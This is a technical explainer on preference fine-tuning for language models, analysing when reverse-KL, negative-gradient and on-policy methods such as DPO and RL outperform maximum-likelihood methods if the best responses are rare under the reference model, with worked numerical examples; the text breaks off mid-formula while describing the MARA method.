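# When mode-seeking training beats maximum likelihood: the role of where high-reward responses sit under the reference model

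## The claim, and the terms needed to state it

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training. Developers collect judgements about which of two responses is better and use them to change what the model writes. Some methods only make the good responses more likely. Others also make the bad responses less likely, either by contrasting the two responses in a pair or by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, each response receives a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

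The kind of training method a task needs may depend on how often the model already produces the task's best responses. Suppose a model usually answers in about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). If the developer wants the shortest possible answers, training has to move probability from nearly everything the model writes to responses it hardly ever writes. If the developer wants answers of about 200 tokens, the model needs little change. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested both tasks in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. For short answers, a method that lowered the probability of rejected responses did far better than one that only raised the probability of preferred responses. For answers of the usual length, the two methods performed about the same. The researchers argue that this pattern is general.

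### Rewards, preferences and the reference policy

A policy is a language model viewed as a probability distribution, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes response y to prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model that preference training starts from, usually one already fine-tuned on good example responses. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, typically both sampled from π_ref, and a label marking which one a person or another model preferred. The preferred response is y_w and the rejected one is y_l, for "win" and "lose".

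The theory assumes that a reward function r(x,y), a number for how good each response is, lies behind these labels. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two:

P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = exp(r(x,y_1)) / (exp(r(x,y_1)) + exp(r(x,y_2))) = σ(r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, while a response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula follows if a judge perceives each reward with Gumbel-distributed random error and picks the response that looks better. Only differences in reward matter, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves the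 probabilities unchanged. Developers can fit a reward model, a network that estimates r, by maximising the probability that the formula gives to the recorded choices. The reward peak is the set of responses with the highest reward for a prompt.

Most methods then aim, directly or indirectly, at one objective. For each prompt, find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref), with y sampled from π

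The second term penalizes moving away from the reference policy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y)), which is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

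The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward. A small calculation shows how much β matters for a rare response. Suppose a common response has probability 0.1 under π_ref and a rare one 0.001, and the rare one has the higher reward by 1. Under π*, the ratio of rare to common is 0.01 · exp(1/β). With β = 0.1 the rare response ends up about 220 times as likely as the common one. With β = 0.5 the common response is still more than 13 times as likely as the rare one, even after perfect training. A response with probability zero under π_ref stays at zero for any β.

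### The methods

Two differences between training methods matter for the claim. The first is whether the responses come from a fixed dataset or are freshly sampled from the current model. Training on fresh samples from the current model is called on-policy. The second is whether the update has a negative gradient, a part that explicitly lowers the likelihood of a particular response. The table gives the loss that each method minimises, omitting the prompt. Here h(y) is log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), r̄ is the reward rescaled to mean zero and variance one within a batch, and A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better a response is than the model's usual one.

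| Method | Loss | On-policy | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pref-FT | −log π(y_w) | no | no |
| Best-of-N distillation | −log π(y_best) | either | no |
| Reward-weighted regression (RWR) | −exp(r̄(y)/β) · log π(y) | either | no |
| DPO | −log σ(β·h(y_w) − β·h(y_l)) | no, in its standard form | yes |
| IPO | (h(y_w) − h(y_l) − 1/(2τ))² | no, in its standard form | yes |
| REINFORCE | −r̄(y) · log π(y) | yes | yes |
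| PPO | −min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A), with ρ = π(y)/π_old(y) | yes | yes |

The maximum-likelihood methods are Pref-FT, best-of-N distillation and RWR. Pref-FT is ordinary supervised training on the preferred responses, with the rejected ones discarded. Best-of-N distillation samples N responses to a prompt and trains on the one with the highest reward (y_best). RWR keeps every sample but weights it by an exponential of its reward, so a poor response gets a weight near zero but never a negative one. These methods lower the probability of a bad response only indirectly, because probabilities have to sum to one.

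DPO (direct preference optimization) and IPO (identity policy optimization) are contrastive methods that train on pairs of responses. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by solving the formula for π* for the reward, which gives r(x,y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x), which can't be computed in practice, cancels. The resulting loss applies directly to the policy and requires no separate reward model or sampling during training. Its gradient raises log π(y_w) and lowers log π(y_l) with the same weight, σ(β·h(y_l) − β·h(y_w)). That weight is close to 1 when the policy ranks the pair badly wrong and shrinks as the ranking becomes correct.

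IPO has the same two-sided push but uses a squared loss, which is smallest when the gap between the two log-ratios is 1/(2τ). The constant τ plays the role of β. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that IPO makes this change because DPO can learn policies with too little regularisation, which drift towards always giving the same answer.

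REINFORCE and PPO (proximal policy optimization) are reinforcement-learning methods in which the model samples a response, a reward model scores it, and the update changes the response's likelihood in proportion to the score. Since r̄ has mean zero, responses below the batch average get a negative weight, which produces the negative gradient. PPO uses each sample for several updates, and limits how much a sample counts once its probability has moved far from its value under π_old, the policy that generated it. A more recent variant, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes GRPO and its variants as a standard component of the later stages of training, so negative gradients are common in practice.

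### Forward and reverse KL

KL is not symmetric, so the order of the two distributions affects what a model learns. Forward KL is KL(target‖model) and reverse KL is KL(model‖target). The standard example has a target with two peaks and a model that can form only one. Suppose the target puts 49.5% of its probability on very short answers, 49.5% on very long ones and 1% on answers in between. A wide model puts a third of its probability on each group, while a narrow model puts 98% on short answers and 1% on each of the other two groups.

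The wide model fits better under forward KL (0.36 against 1.59), while the narrow one fits better under reverse KL (0.63 against 0.91). Forward KL averages over the target, so it grows without limit as the model's probability on some part of the target goes to zero, as *TMPO* (2026) explains in a comparison of the two. Reverse KL averages over the model's output, so a peak the model doesn't cover adds almost nothing, while probability placed in the valley between the peaks adds a lot. A mode is a peak, so forward KL is usually called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking.

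Maximum likelihood minimises forward KL. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) shows that the log-likelihood loss equals KL(data‖model) up to a constant. KL-regularised reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL. Substituting the formula for π* into its objective gives β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*), where only the second term depends on π. With samples from π_ref and weights exp(r/β), the target of RWR is also π*, so RWR and reinforcement learning can have the same target policy and differ in the direction of the divergence.

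The contrastive methods fit this division less neatly. Offline DPO and IPO do not minimise a reverse KL to π*, but Tajwar and colleagues still call them mode-seeking, arguing that the probability taken from rejected responses goes disproportionately to responses the model already favours. They also count the on-policy versions of best-of-N and RWR as mode-seeking, although neither has a negative gradient. Their use of "mode-seeking" therefore covers two separable properties, negative gradients and on-policy sampling, and an experiment that varies one may not be evidence about the other.

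The paper's argument is that reverse KL can shift probability between responses faster than forward KL before training has converged. The two-peak picture doesn't directly apply here because it depends on a model too simple to match its target. A large language model is flexible enough that minimizing either divergence could in principle produce the same distribution.

The penalty β · KL(π‖π_ref), which measures distance from the starting model, is easily confused with the KL in the training objective, KL(π‖π*), which measures distance from the goal. A developer can choose the direction of the penalty separately, and neither direction turns reinforcement learning into maximum likelihood. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats both options. A penalty KL(π_ref‖π) pushes the policy to keep covering everything the reference policy covers,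 while KL(π‖π_ref) pushes it to stay where the reference policy puts most of its probability.

The two terms can even oppose each other. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse onto few answers, and the KL penalty opposes it. Names can also mislead. Zeng and colleagues call the penalty KL(π‖π_0) "forward", where π_0 is a default policy. Readers therefore have to check the formula for the order of the arguments and what the second distribution is.

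### What the paper claims

Tajwar and colleagues make their claim at two strengths. The general version, in the abstract, is that methods with on-policy sampling or a negative gradient outperform offline and maximum-likelihood methods. (In the conference version, Tajwar and colleagues write "and" where the preprint has "or", which read literally is a claim about the combination.)

The conditional version of the claim is more informative. Compared with offline supervised training, a negative gradient helps and on-policy sampling is generally beneficial when the reward peak is in "less likely regions" of the reference policy. When the reference policy already gives the peak high probability, offline supervised methods "can work well", and negative gradients and on-policy sampling may both be unnecessary. A single counterexample would not refute the claim, because it is hedged with "generally",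 "can" and "may". But if the claim is right, the advantage of making bad responses less likely should shrink as the reward peak moves towards what the model already writes.

The claim comes with two conditions. The first concerns the distance between the reward peak and the reference policy. The paper allows any divergence between π_ref and exp(r) as a measure of this distance, and compares it to the concentrability coefficient, which is used in reinforcement-learning theory to measure how poorly one distribution covers another.

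The second condition concerns the preference data. Learning depends on whether the data include responses at or near the peak, because a reward model has to extrapolate to responses unlike those in its training data, and an offline method learns only from the dataset. The paper's formal measure is instead the average probability density of the dataset's responses under π_ref. A dataset can score low on that measure and still cover the peak well, for instance if it is filled with short answers that the model would seldom write. Tajwar and colleagues built such a dataset for one of their length tasks. The paper's summary figure links the benefit of a negative gradient to this kind of skewed data, while the text links it to the position of the peak, so the paper itself does not fully separate the two conditions.

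"Less likely" also covers a wide range of probabilities, so we divide tasks into three cases. In the overlap case, the reward peak lies among responses the reference policy often produces. In the rare-peak case, the reference policy seldom produces peak responses, but does so often enough for sampling to find them. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, ten samples contain a peak response about 1% of the time, and a thousand samples about 63% of the time. In the unsampled case, peak responses are so unlikely that no practical amount of sampling finds them. At a probability of 1 in a billion, even a million samples contain one only about 0.1% of the time. The boundary between the last two cases depends on how many samples a developer can draw, so the same task can be rare-peak for one developer and unsampled for another.

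The original claim does not separately address the case where the model never samples responses at the reward peak. Tajwar and colleagues come closest in their conclusion, where they note that on-policy sampling in practice needs preference data with broader coverage than the reference policy. The case matters because on-policy training can reinforce only responses the model samples, however much the negative gradient lowers the probability of other responses.

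The paper's experiments used the language models Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were length rewards and general instruction-following, with no mathematics or code that a program could check. Later work is a harder test of the claim because it uses larger models and tasks with checkable answers.

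## What the gradients do to a rare good response

Tajwar and colleagues support their claim with experiments and a short theory. Three lemmas connect each family of methods to a divergence, either forward or reverse KL, and a fourth lemma and a theorem compare how fast the two divergences move probability. They use this theory to explain why mode-seeking methods do well. But when the best response is rare, numerical calculations from the theory show that forward KL would raise its probability faster than reverse KL if both could use exact gradients. Maximum-likelihood methods instead fall behind because their training data contain so few of the best responses.

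### Which divergence each method minimises

Lemma 6.1 restates the earlier identity showing that on-policy reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL to π*. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) reproduce it in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* for tasks where a program marks each answer right or wrong. They add that as β shrinks to zero, the target becomes the reference policy with its wrong answers removed.

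The lemma also covers on-policy weighted likelihood, such as RWR on fresh samples, but the proof simply assumes that these methods share the reinforcement-learning objective. A direct calculation gives something close to that. If F(y) is the weight on response y and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, the average update on fresh samples is

Σ π(y) · F(y) · ∇log π(y)

which is the gradient of the expected weight. One step of on-policy RWR is therefore a reinforcement-learning step with exp(r/β) as the reward and no KL penalty.

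The same formula implies that subtracting a constant from every weight leaves the average on-policy update unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) is therefore zero. Centring the weights, which makes some of them negative in REINFORCE, thus changes only how much a single step on fresh samples varies between batches. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture in their conclusion that negative gradients may help by lowering the variance of the learning signal.

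Lemma 6.2 concerns offline contrastive methods such as DPO, in which each update adds c₁ · ∇log π(y_w) for the preferred response and subtracts c₂ · ∇log π(y_l) for the dispreferred one. For any model, there are some pairs for which the margin, log π(y_w) − log π(y_l), ends up at least as wide with a negative gradient (c₂ > 0) as without one. The lemma does not establish whether the pairs in a real dataset have this property. The second part of the lemma shows that if the gradients of the two log-likelihoods do not point in similar directions, the preferred response also becomes more likely than it would without the negative gradient.

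A simplified model shows when that condition fails. Suppose each response y has its own logit f(y), which training can adjust independently of the others. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities: π(y) = exp(f(y)) / Σ exp(f). In one small step with learning rate η, the negative gradient adds η · c₂ · (1 − π(y_l) + π(y_w)) to the margin. This amount is always positive, so the margin widens for every pair.

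The effect of a negative gradient on the best response depends on which response it pushes down. Take a prompt with three possible responses: a bad one with probability 0.90, a fair one with 0.09 and the best one with 0.01. Training on the best response alone raises its log-probability at a rate of 1.80 per unit of learning rate. Adding a negative gradient of equal strength on the bad response increases the rate to 1.89. Adding it on the fair response instead cuts the rate to 1.08, because nearly all the probability taken from the fair response goes to the bad one. Tajwar and colleagues call this behaviour mode-seeking, and when the best response is rare, it shifts probability to the wrong response.

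Offline weighted likelihood training on samples from π_ref, with fixed, non-negative weights F(y), minimises forward KL to a target proportional to π_ref(y) · F(y) (Lemma 6.3). The target is π* under RWR's weights, but the weights implied by Pref-FT or best-of-N distillation give a different target that can lie much closer to π_ref.

### One step towards the same target

The speed comparison leaves these differences aside and gives both divergences the same target. Let p be the model's current distribution and q the target, again with an independent logit for each response. By Lemma 6.4, one gradient step changes the logits as follows, up to a constant that is the same for all responses:

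Forward KL: η · (q − p)

Reverse KL: η · p · [log(q/p) + KL(p‖q)]

The reverse-KL step has the response's current probability p as a factor, so it is very small for a response that the model almost never produces, even if the target assigns that response nearly all the probability.

Theorem 6.5 uses these formulas to compare how much one response gains on another in a single step. In case 1, two responses have the same current probability p but different targets, q₁ > q₂. The better response gains on the other by η · (q₁ − q₂) under forward KL and by η · p · (log q₁ − log q₂) under reverse KL. By the theorem, the reverse-KL gain is larger if p lies between two bounds that depend on "appropriate positive constants".

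The proof shows how restrictive the lower bound is. By the mean value theorem, log q₁ − log q₂ equals (q₁ − q₂)/c for some c between the two targets. The reverse-KL gain minus the forward-KL gain is therefore

η · (q₁ − q₂) · (p/c − 1)

which is positive only if p is greater than c. Solving for c gives (q₁ − q₂)/(log q₁ − log q₂), known as the logarithmic mean of the two targets. For targets of 0.90 and 0.05, c is about 0.29. If both responses currently have probability 0.45, the better one gains 1.30η under reverse KL and 0.85η under forward KL. If both have probability 0.01, it still gains 0.85η under forward KL but only 0.03η under reverse KL. Case 1 thus applies when the model already produces the good response often. A rare peak violates its condition.

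In case 2, two responses have equal targets well above their current probabilities, and one is already more common than the other. Forward KL raises the logit of the rarer response more, because that response is further below its target, while reverse KL can raise the logit of the more common one more. Suppose a bad response has probability 0.80 and two equally good ones have 0.19 and 0.01, with targets of 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49. Forward KL raises the logits of the good responses by 0.30η and 0.48η, and reverse KL raises them by 0.70η and 0.07η. If any good answer will do, concentrating on the more common one is the faster way to a high reward. Reverse KL has this advantage only if at least one good response is already fairly common.

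In Case 3, two responses have equal targets far below their current probabilities, and reverse KL lowers the more common one's probability more strongly. The theorem requires the targets to be "sufficiently small", which for a rare peak means extremely small. This limits the case's relevance to rare peaks, although it seems suited to them because the model has to move probability away from a common bad response.

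In the three-response example, the target now gives 0.90 to the best response and 0.05 to each of the others. The steps are in units of η.

| Response | Current probability | Target | Forward-KL step | Reverse-KL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.85 | −0.25 |
| Fair | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.04 | +0.18 |
| Best | 0.01 | 0.90 | +0.89 | +0.07 |

Forward KL moves the logit of the best response more than 12 times as far as reverse KL does. A higher learning rate would not fix reverse KL, because its step also has a worse direction. It raises the fair response more than the best one, even though the fair response is already above its target.

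Forward KL also removes the bad response faster. The bad response loses 0.81 relative to the fair one under forward KL and 0.43 under reverse KL. Reverse KL would be faster here, as in case 3, only if the targets of the bad and fair responses were below about 4 × 10⁻²². Lower targets strengthen the push against the bad response, but they also increase the KL(p‖q) term, which cancels nearly all of the extra push.

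With exact gradients, the theory favours reverse KL when the model already often produces a good response, and forward KL when the only good response is rare. This is the opposite of what would support the conditional claim.

### Evidence from distillation

One way to check this is distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher model's output probabilities. Since the teacher provides the probability of every possible next token, researchers can compute either divergence at a given position without first finding good responses.

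*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (Cho, Jeon and Choo, November 2026) reports a controlled test with targets that the student could not guess. The teacher could read a document listing random codes for 64 keys, while the student, which started as the same model, had to learn the codes through training. The experiments varied the length of the codes and the number of possible symbols, and tested each KL direction with both the teacher's outputs and the student's own as training text.

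Both reverse-KL versions learned more slowly than both forward-KL versions. In the easiest setting Cho and colleagues describe, forward KL reached its ceiling within 100 steps, while reverse KL was still improving at step 400. With more possible symbols, each correct symbol was less likely under the student, and reverse KL increasingly failed to learn the codes, while forward KL stayed at its ceiling. The source of the text made little difference to reverse KL in this comparison, which suggests that the factor p in its gradient caused the slower learning.

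The source of the training outputs did matter for forward KL once the codes were long. Recall stayed near the ceiling when forward KL used the teacher's outputs, but collapsed beyond a few dozen tokens when it used the student's own. If the student gets the first symbol wrong, the rest of that sample only trains it on what follows a wrong beginning, so it can't learn how the correct code continues.

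Cho and colleagues also trained models on questions about real scientific papers and scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. Forward KL on the teacher's outputs scored 0.44 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.41 with Qwen3-8B, while reverse KL on the student's outputs scored 0.39 and 0.30. The two methods differ in both the divergence and the source of the text, so the random-code test is clearer evidence about the gradient.

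Other distillation research questions whether the terms "mode-seeking" and "mode-covering" fit language models. *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) points out that the textbook picture assumes continuous distributions and a single-peaked model, whereas language models choose from a discrete vocabulary. The paper derives the same logit gradients as Lemma 6.4 and proves that, for either divergence, these gradients are all zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly. In its toy runs, training with either divergence reached the target after 200 epochs (passes through the training data), whatever the target's shape.

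Tajwar and colleagues' argument is about training before it converges, and Wu and colleagues also find a difference between forward and reverse KL at that stage. Early in training, forward KL fits the "head" of the target, the tokens with high target probability, while reverse KL fits the "tail". A rare peak belongs to the head because its target probability is high, even though its current probability is low, so this finding agrees with the three-response example.

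Their explanation for the tail is less convincing. They argue that reverse KL prioritizes tokens with low target probability because these contribute the largest terms to the loss, but a large term in the loss doesn't imply a large gradient. In the three-response example, the bad response accounts for almost all of the reverse-KL loss (2.60 of 2.61), yet its logit moves by only −0.25.

The practical differences in Wu and colleagues' experiments were small. They distilled two pairs of models and compared the students' answers on three instruction-following test sets by Rouge-L, another measure of overlap with a reference answer. Reverse KL scored 0.1 to 1.7 points higher in five of the six comparisons, and forward KL scored 0.8 points higher in the sixth.

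Even this ranking depends on the set-up. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, found that reverse KL does better at temperature 1 but that forward KL consistently does better at higher temperatures, which flatten the teacher's distribution and give less likely tokens more weight. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that the two divergences are equivalent only if the student has enough capacity to match the teacher and training reaches the optimum, conditions that rarely hold in distillation. A student with a tenth of the teacher's parameters may be unable to copy it, in which case the choice of divergence affects even the final result. This objection is weaker for preference training, which usually doesn't change the model's size.

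### Maximum likelihood has no samples from the target

In preference training, no teacher supplies the target probabilities. The forward-KL step of +0.89 for the best response is an average over samples from the target q, 90% of which are the best response. A maximum-likelihood method has samples from π_ref instead, and only 1% of those are the best response. It can select or reweight these samples, but the selection limits how far it can move the policy.

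Best-of-N distillation can raise the probability of any response at most N-fold, even if the model copies the winners perfectly. A response can win only if it is among the N samples, and the chance that a given response y appears at least once is 1 − (1 − π_ref(y))^N, which is never more than N · π_ref(y). With N = 16, a best response that starts at probability 0.001 ends at about 0.016.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact distribution of best-of-N winners and shows that it also solves a KL-regularised reinforcement-learning problem with β = 1/(N − 1). Apart from a small correction, the reward in that problem is the logarithm of the response's quantile, where the quantile is the share of the reference policy's responses that are no better. This reward is very low for bad responses but almost the same for good and excellent ones, since log 0.99 and log 0.999 are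 nearly equal.

Sessa and colleagues also compared forward and reverse KL on a summarisation model, with the best-of-8 distribution as the target for both. Forward KL gave lower reward than reverse KL. But a best-of-8 target raises a response's probability at most eightfold, so we can't tell from this experiment how well either divergence would work with a target that gives most of its probability to a very rare response.

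Repeated rounds overcome the N-fold limit. Best-of-N sampling from a model that has already learned the best-of-N distribution is the same as best-of-N² sampling from the original model, and M rounds are the same as best-of-N^M. If N = 4 and the best response starts with probability 0.001, one round raises that probability to about 0.004 and five rounds raise it to about 0.64. But each round needs fresh samples from the updated model, so an offline method can do only the first round.

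The arithmetic also assumes that the best response appears in the samples. If its starting probability is 1 in a billion, 15 perfect rounds would be enough in theory, but the first round would almost certainly produce no example of it to train on.

Pref-FT on pairs from π_ref is the case N = 2. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies models that repeatedly retrain on the preferred one of K samples, chosen by a rule like the Bradley–Terry model's. One round multiplies a response's probability by a factor between 0 and K. For K = 2, the factor is twice the response's chance of beating a random sample, so Pref-FT can at most double any response's probability.

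Ferbach and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to the highest-reward responses the initial model can produce, assuming the model fits its data perfectly each time. This process never uses a negative gradient, so in principle fresh samples are enough to reach a rare peak, though progress can be slow. Their lower bound on the improvement per round is proportional to the variance of exp(r). If all responses except the peak have the same reward, that variance is nearly proportional to the probability of the peak, so the guaranteed improvement is small at first.

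The N-fold limit does not apply to RWR because its weights can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the bad, fair and best responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β is 0.1. One best response then has about 500 million times the weight of a bad one. A batch of 64 samples contains a best response about 47% of the time, and in those batches it determines almost the entire update. In the other batches, the method trains mostly on fair responses. RWR therefore has the correct target, but its training is very noisy.

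Importance weighting has a similar problem. Kruszewski and colleagues minimise forward KL using samples from the current model, weighting each by the ratio of its target probability to its current probability. In the three-response example, the best response, which the model produces 1% of the time, gets a weight of 90. The update equals the forward-KL step on average, but large ratios make it noisy, so Kruszewski and colleagues cap the ratios. A cap of 10 would reduce the average push on the best response's logit from 0.89 to about 0.11.

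### The same first step, different stopping points

Pref-FT and DPO can train on the same pairs, so comparing them isolates the effect of the negative gradient. Suppose both responses in each pair come from π_ref and every response has an independent logit. Let W(y) be the probability that y beats a random response from π_ref, and L(y) the probability that it loses. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, so W and L sum to one.

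A response y is the winner of a pair with probability 2 · π(y) · W(y). Pref-FT moves each logit by the difference between how often the response wins and how often the model produces it:

2 · π(y) · W(y) − π(y) = π(y) · [W(y) − L(y)]

DPO moves the winner's logit up and the loser's down by the same amount. At the start, the policy equals π_ref, so the weight σ(0) is ½ for every pair, and the average step is

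β · ½ · [2 · π(y) · W(y) − 2 · π(y) · L(y)] = β · π(y) · [W(y) − L(y)]

The first steps point in the same direction and differ only by the factor β, which a change in learning rate can offset. IPO's first step also points in this direction. If the judges never make mistakes, W(y) − L(y) is the probability that the other response is worse minus the probability that it is better. For the bad, fair and best responses in the example, the steps are −0.090, +0.080 and +0.010. As with reverse KL, the fair response gets a much larger increase than the best one, because every method's first step is proportional to π(y).

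The methods diverge after the first step. The table shows the distributions training would reach if it ran to completion with error-free labels.

| Method | Bad | Fair | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Pref-FT | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Best-of-8 distillation | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| IPO with τ = 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| DPO | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Pref-FT stops once the model produces each response as often as it appears among the winners, and 81% of the winners are bad responses that beat another bad response. IPO stops when the gaps between log-ratios are as close as possible to 1/(2τ). DPO has no stopping point with error-free labels because its weight on a pair never reaches zero. The gaps keep growing, and the best response ends up with all the probability.

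That final result is misleading about what DPO does in a realistic amount of training. Fair-over-bad pairs make up 16.2% of the data, best-over-bad pairs 1.8% and best-over-fair pairs only 0.18%, so the fair-over-bad pairs dominate early on. In a numerical calculation that follows the average DPO update in small steps with β = 0.1, the probability of the best response first rises to about 0.02, roughly where Pref-FT would leave it. It then falls to a few in a million while the fair response takes nearly all the probability. The rare best-over-fair pairs eventually reverse this, but the best response needs several hundred times as many steps to overtake the fair one as the fair one needed to overtake the bad one. With β = 1, the probability of the best response no longer falls, but it still rises slowly.

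If a developer stopped DPO during the long middle phase, the model would have a much higher average reward than one trained with Pref-FT. Nearly all its responses would be fair, while 81% of the Pref-FT model's would be bad. But it would produce the best response less often than before training. A higher average reward is therefore weak evidence that a negative gradient has moved the model to the reward peak. The gradient may only have moved it from common bad responses to less common fair ones.

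For simplicity, these calculations keep uninformative pairs in the data, so the judge picks either response when both are bad. If the developer discards such ties, Pref-FT does much better and stops with a probability of 0.89 on the fair response and 0.11 on the best. The calculations also assume that the labels contain no errors. With Bradley–Terry labels and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, Pref-FT stops with a probability of about 0.017 on the best response. DPO now has a stopping point, π*, which gives the best response a probability above 0.999 when β = 0.1.

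The averages also don't account for the dataset being finite. If the best response had a probability of 1 in 100,000, a dataset of 10,000 pairs would have about an 82% chance of not containing it. With independent logits, Pref-FT would then lower the missing response's logit slightly, while DPO would leave it unchanged.

The most consequential simplification is treating the logits as independent. In a real model, all responses share parameters, so training on one response changes the probabilities of others. *STEPS* (2026), which derives similar gradient formulas for distillation, warns that statements about single logits do not determine the direction of an update to shared parameters. Sharing can hurt, for example when a rejected response closely resembles the preferred one, but it can also help a model reach responses that are absent from its data. A model that learns from 190- and 210-token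 answers that shorter is better may apply the rule to 10-token answers it has never sampled. DPO keeps updating the model in that direction after Pref-FT has stopped, so on a task with such a simple rule it could reach a rare peak much sooner than the three-response example suggests.

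## What reinforcement learning does when the best response is rare

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would reach the policy π* if training ran to completion. π* favours a rare response only if its reward exceeds that of the other responses by enough to outweigh the penalty. Even then, training may not reach π* in a reasonable time. During training, the policy can produce the best response less and less often while its average reward rises. This can happen even when the starting model produces the best response once in six attempts.

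### How large a lead a rare response needs

Dividing the formula for π*(a) by the one for π*(b) cancels the constant Z(x). Taking logarithms gives

log(π*(a)/π*(b)) = log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (r_a − r_b)/β

Complete training therefore adds the reward difference, divided by β, to the log-odds under the reference policy. If a is k times rarer than b, it overtakes b only if

r_a − r_b > β · ln k

The table gives the lead that a needs.

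| How much rarer a is | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.23 | 0.023 | 0.0023 |
| 1,000 times | 0.69 | 0.069 | 0.0069 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.38 | 0.138 | 0.0138 |

So whether a response counts as rare depends on β and the reward gap. The reward lead a response needs is proportional to the logarithm of how many times rarer it is, so a response a million times rarer needs only twice the lead of one a thousand times rarer. The same rule applies to two groups of responses if all responses within a group have the same reward and k is the ratio of the groups' total probabilities.

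GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, tested the rule on a simulated problem with two high-reward regions, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other 1.0. The region with the higher reward was about 6.7 times rarer under the reference policy, so the rule predicts that the trained policy will favor it only when β falls below about 0.132. In the simulation, the policy switched to that region between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

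They describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, the optimal policy gives high probability to a response with a clearly higher reward, even if that response is rare under the reference model.

### When the target is too narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues are mainly concerned that the target often concentrates on a single region even when several are good. One cause is a weak penalty. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one is e^100 (about 3 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other under π*.

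The other cause is equal rewards, which are standard when a program marks answers right or wrong. When r_a = r_b, the last term of the log-odds formula is zero. If one correct solution is 15 times rarer than another under the reference policy, it stays 15 times rarer under π* for any β, even though both can become much more likely relative to wrong answers.

Penalising the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), leaves both causes in place. The best policy is then β · π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio, and a small β again concentrates the policy on the highest-reward responses. Suppose one response has reward 1 and reference probability 0.001, and the only alternative has reward 0.9. At β = 0.01, the rare response gets 96% of the probability under the usual reverse-KL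 penalty and 90% under the forward-KL penalty.

The direction of the KL penalty does change how large a reward lead a rare response needs, though. With two responses and a forward-KL penalty, a becomes more likely than b once its lead exceeds 2β · (π_ref(b) − π_ref(a)), which is never more than 2β, however rare a is. At β = 0.1, a response 1,000 times rarer than the other needs a lead of 0.20, compared with 0.69 under a reverse-KL penalty.

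*The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) found that, on mathematics and database queries, penalties that keep referring to the initial policy improved both pass@1 and pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Part of the gain may come from the method's use of samples from the initial policy, which can include correct answers that the current policy has almost stopped producing.

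Lowering β can also cause problems. The literature review in *SAGE* (2026) reports that weakening the penalty can improve pass@k but often destabilises training, which leads to lower pass@1 or to reward hacking, where the policy exploits flaws in the reward. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when a model cannot represent the ideal target exactly, a low β can also favour a narrow policy over a broad one that is almost as accurate. Suppose the model can learn either a broad policy that is right 99.0% of the time or a narrow one that is right 99.9% of the time, and the narrow policy's KL from the reference policy is larger by 2. The narrow policy then scores higher on the objective whenever β is below 0.0045.

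GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards instead. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for a good response. Among the good responses in a batch, it picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z. Each good response y then gets the reward

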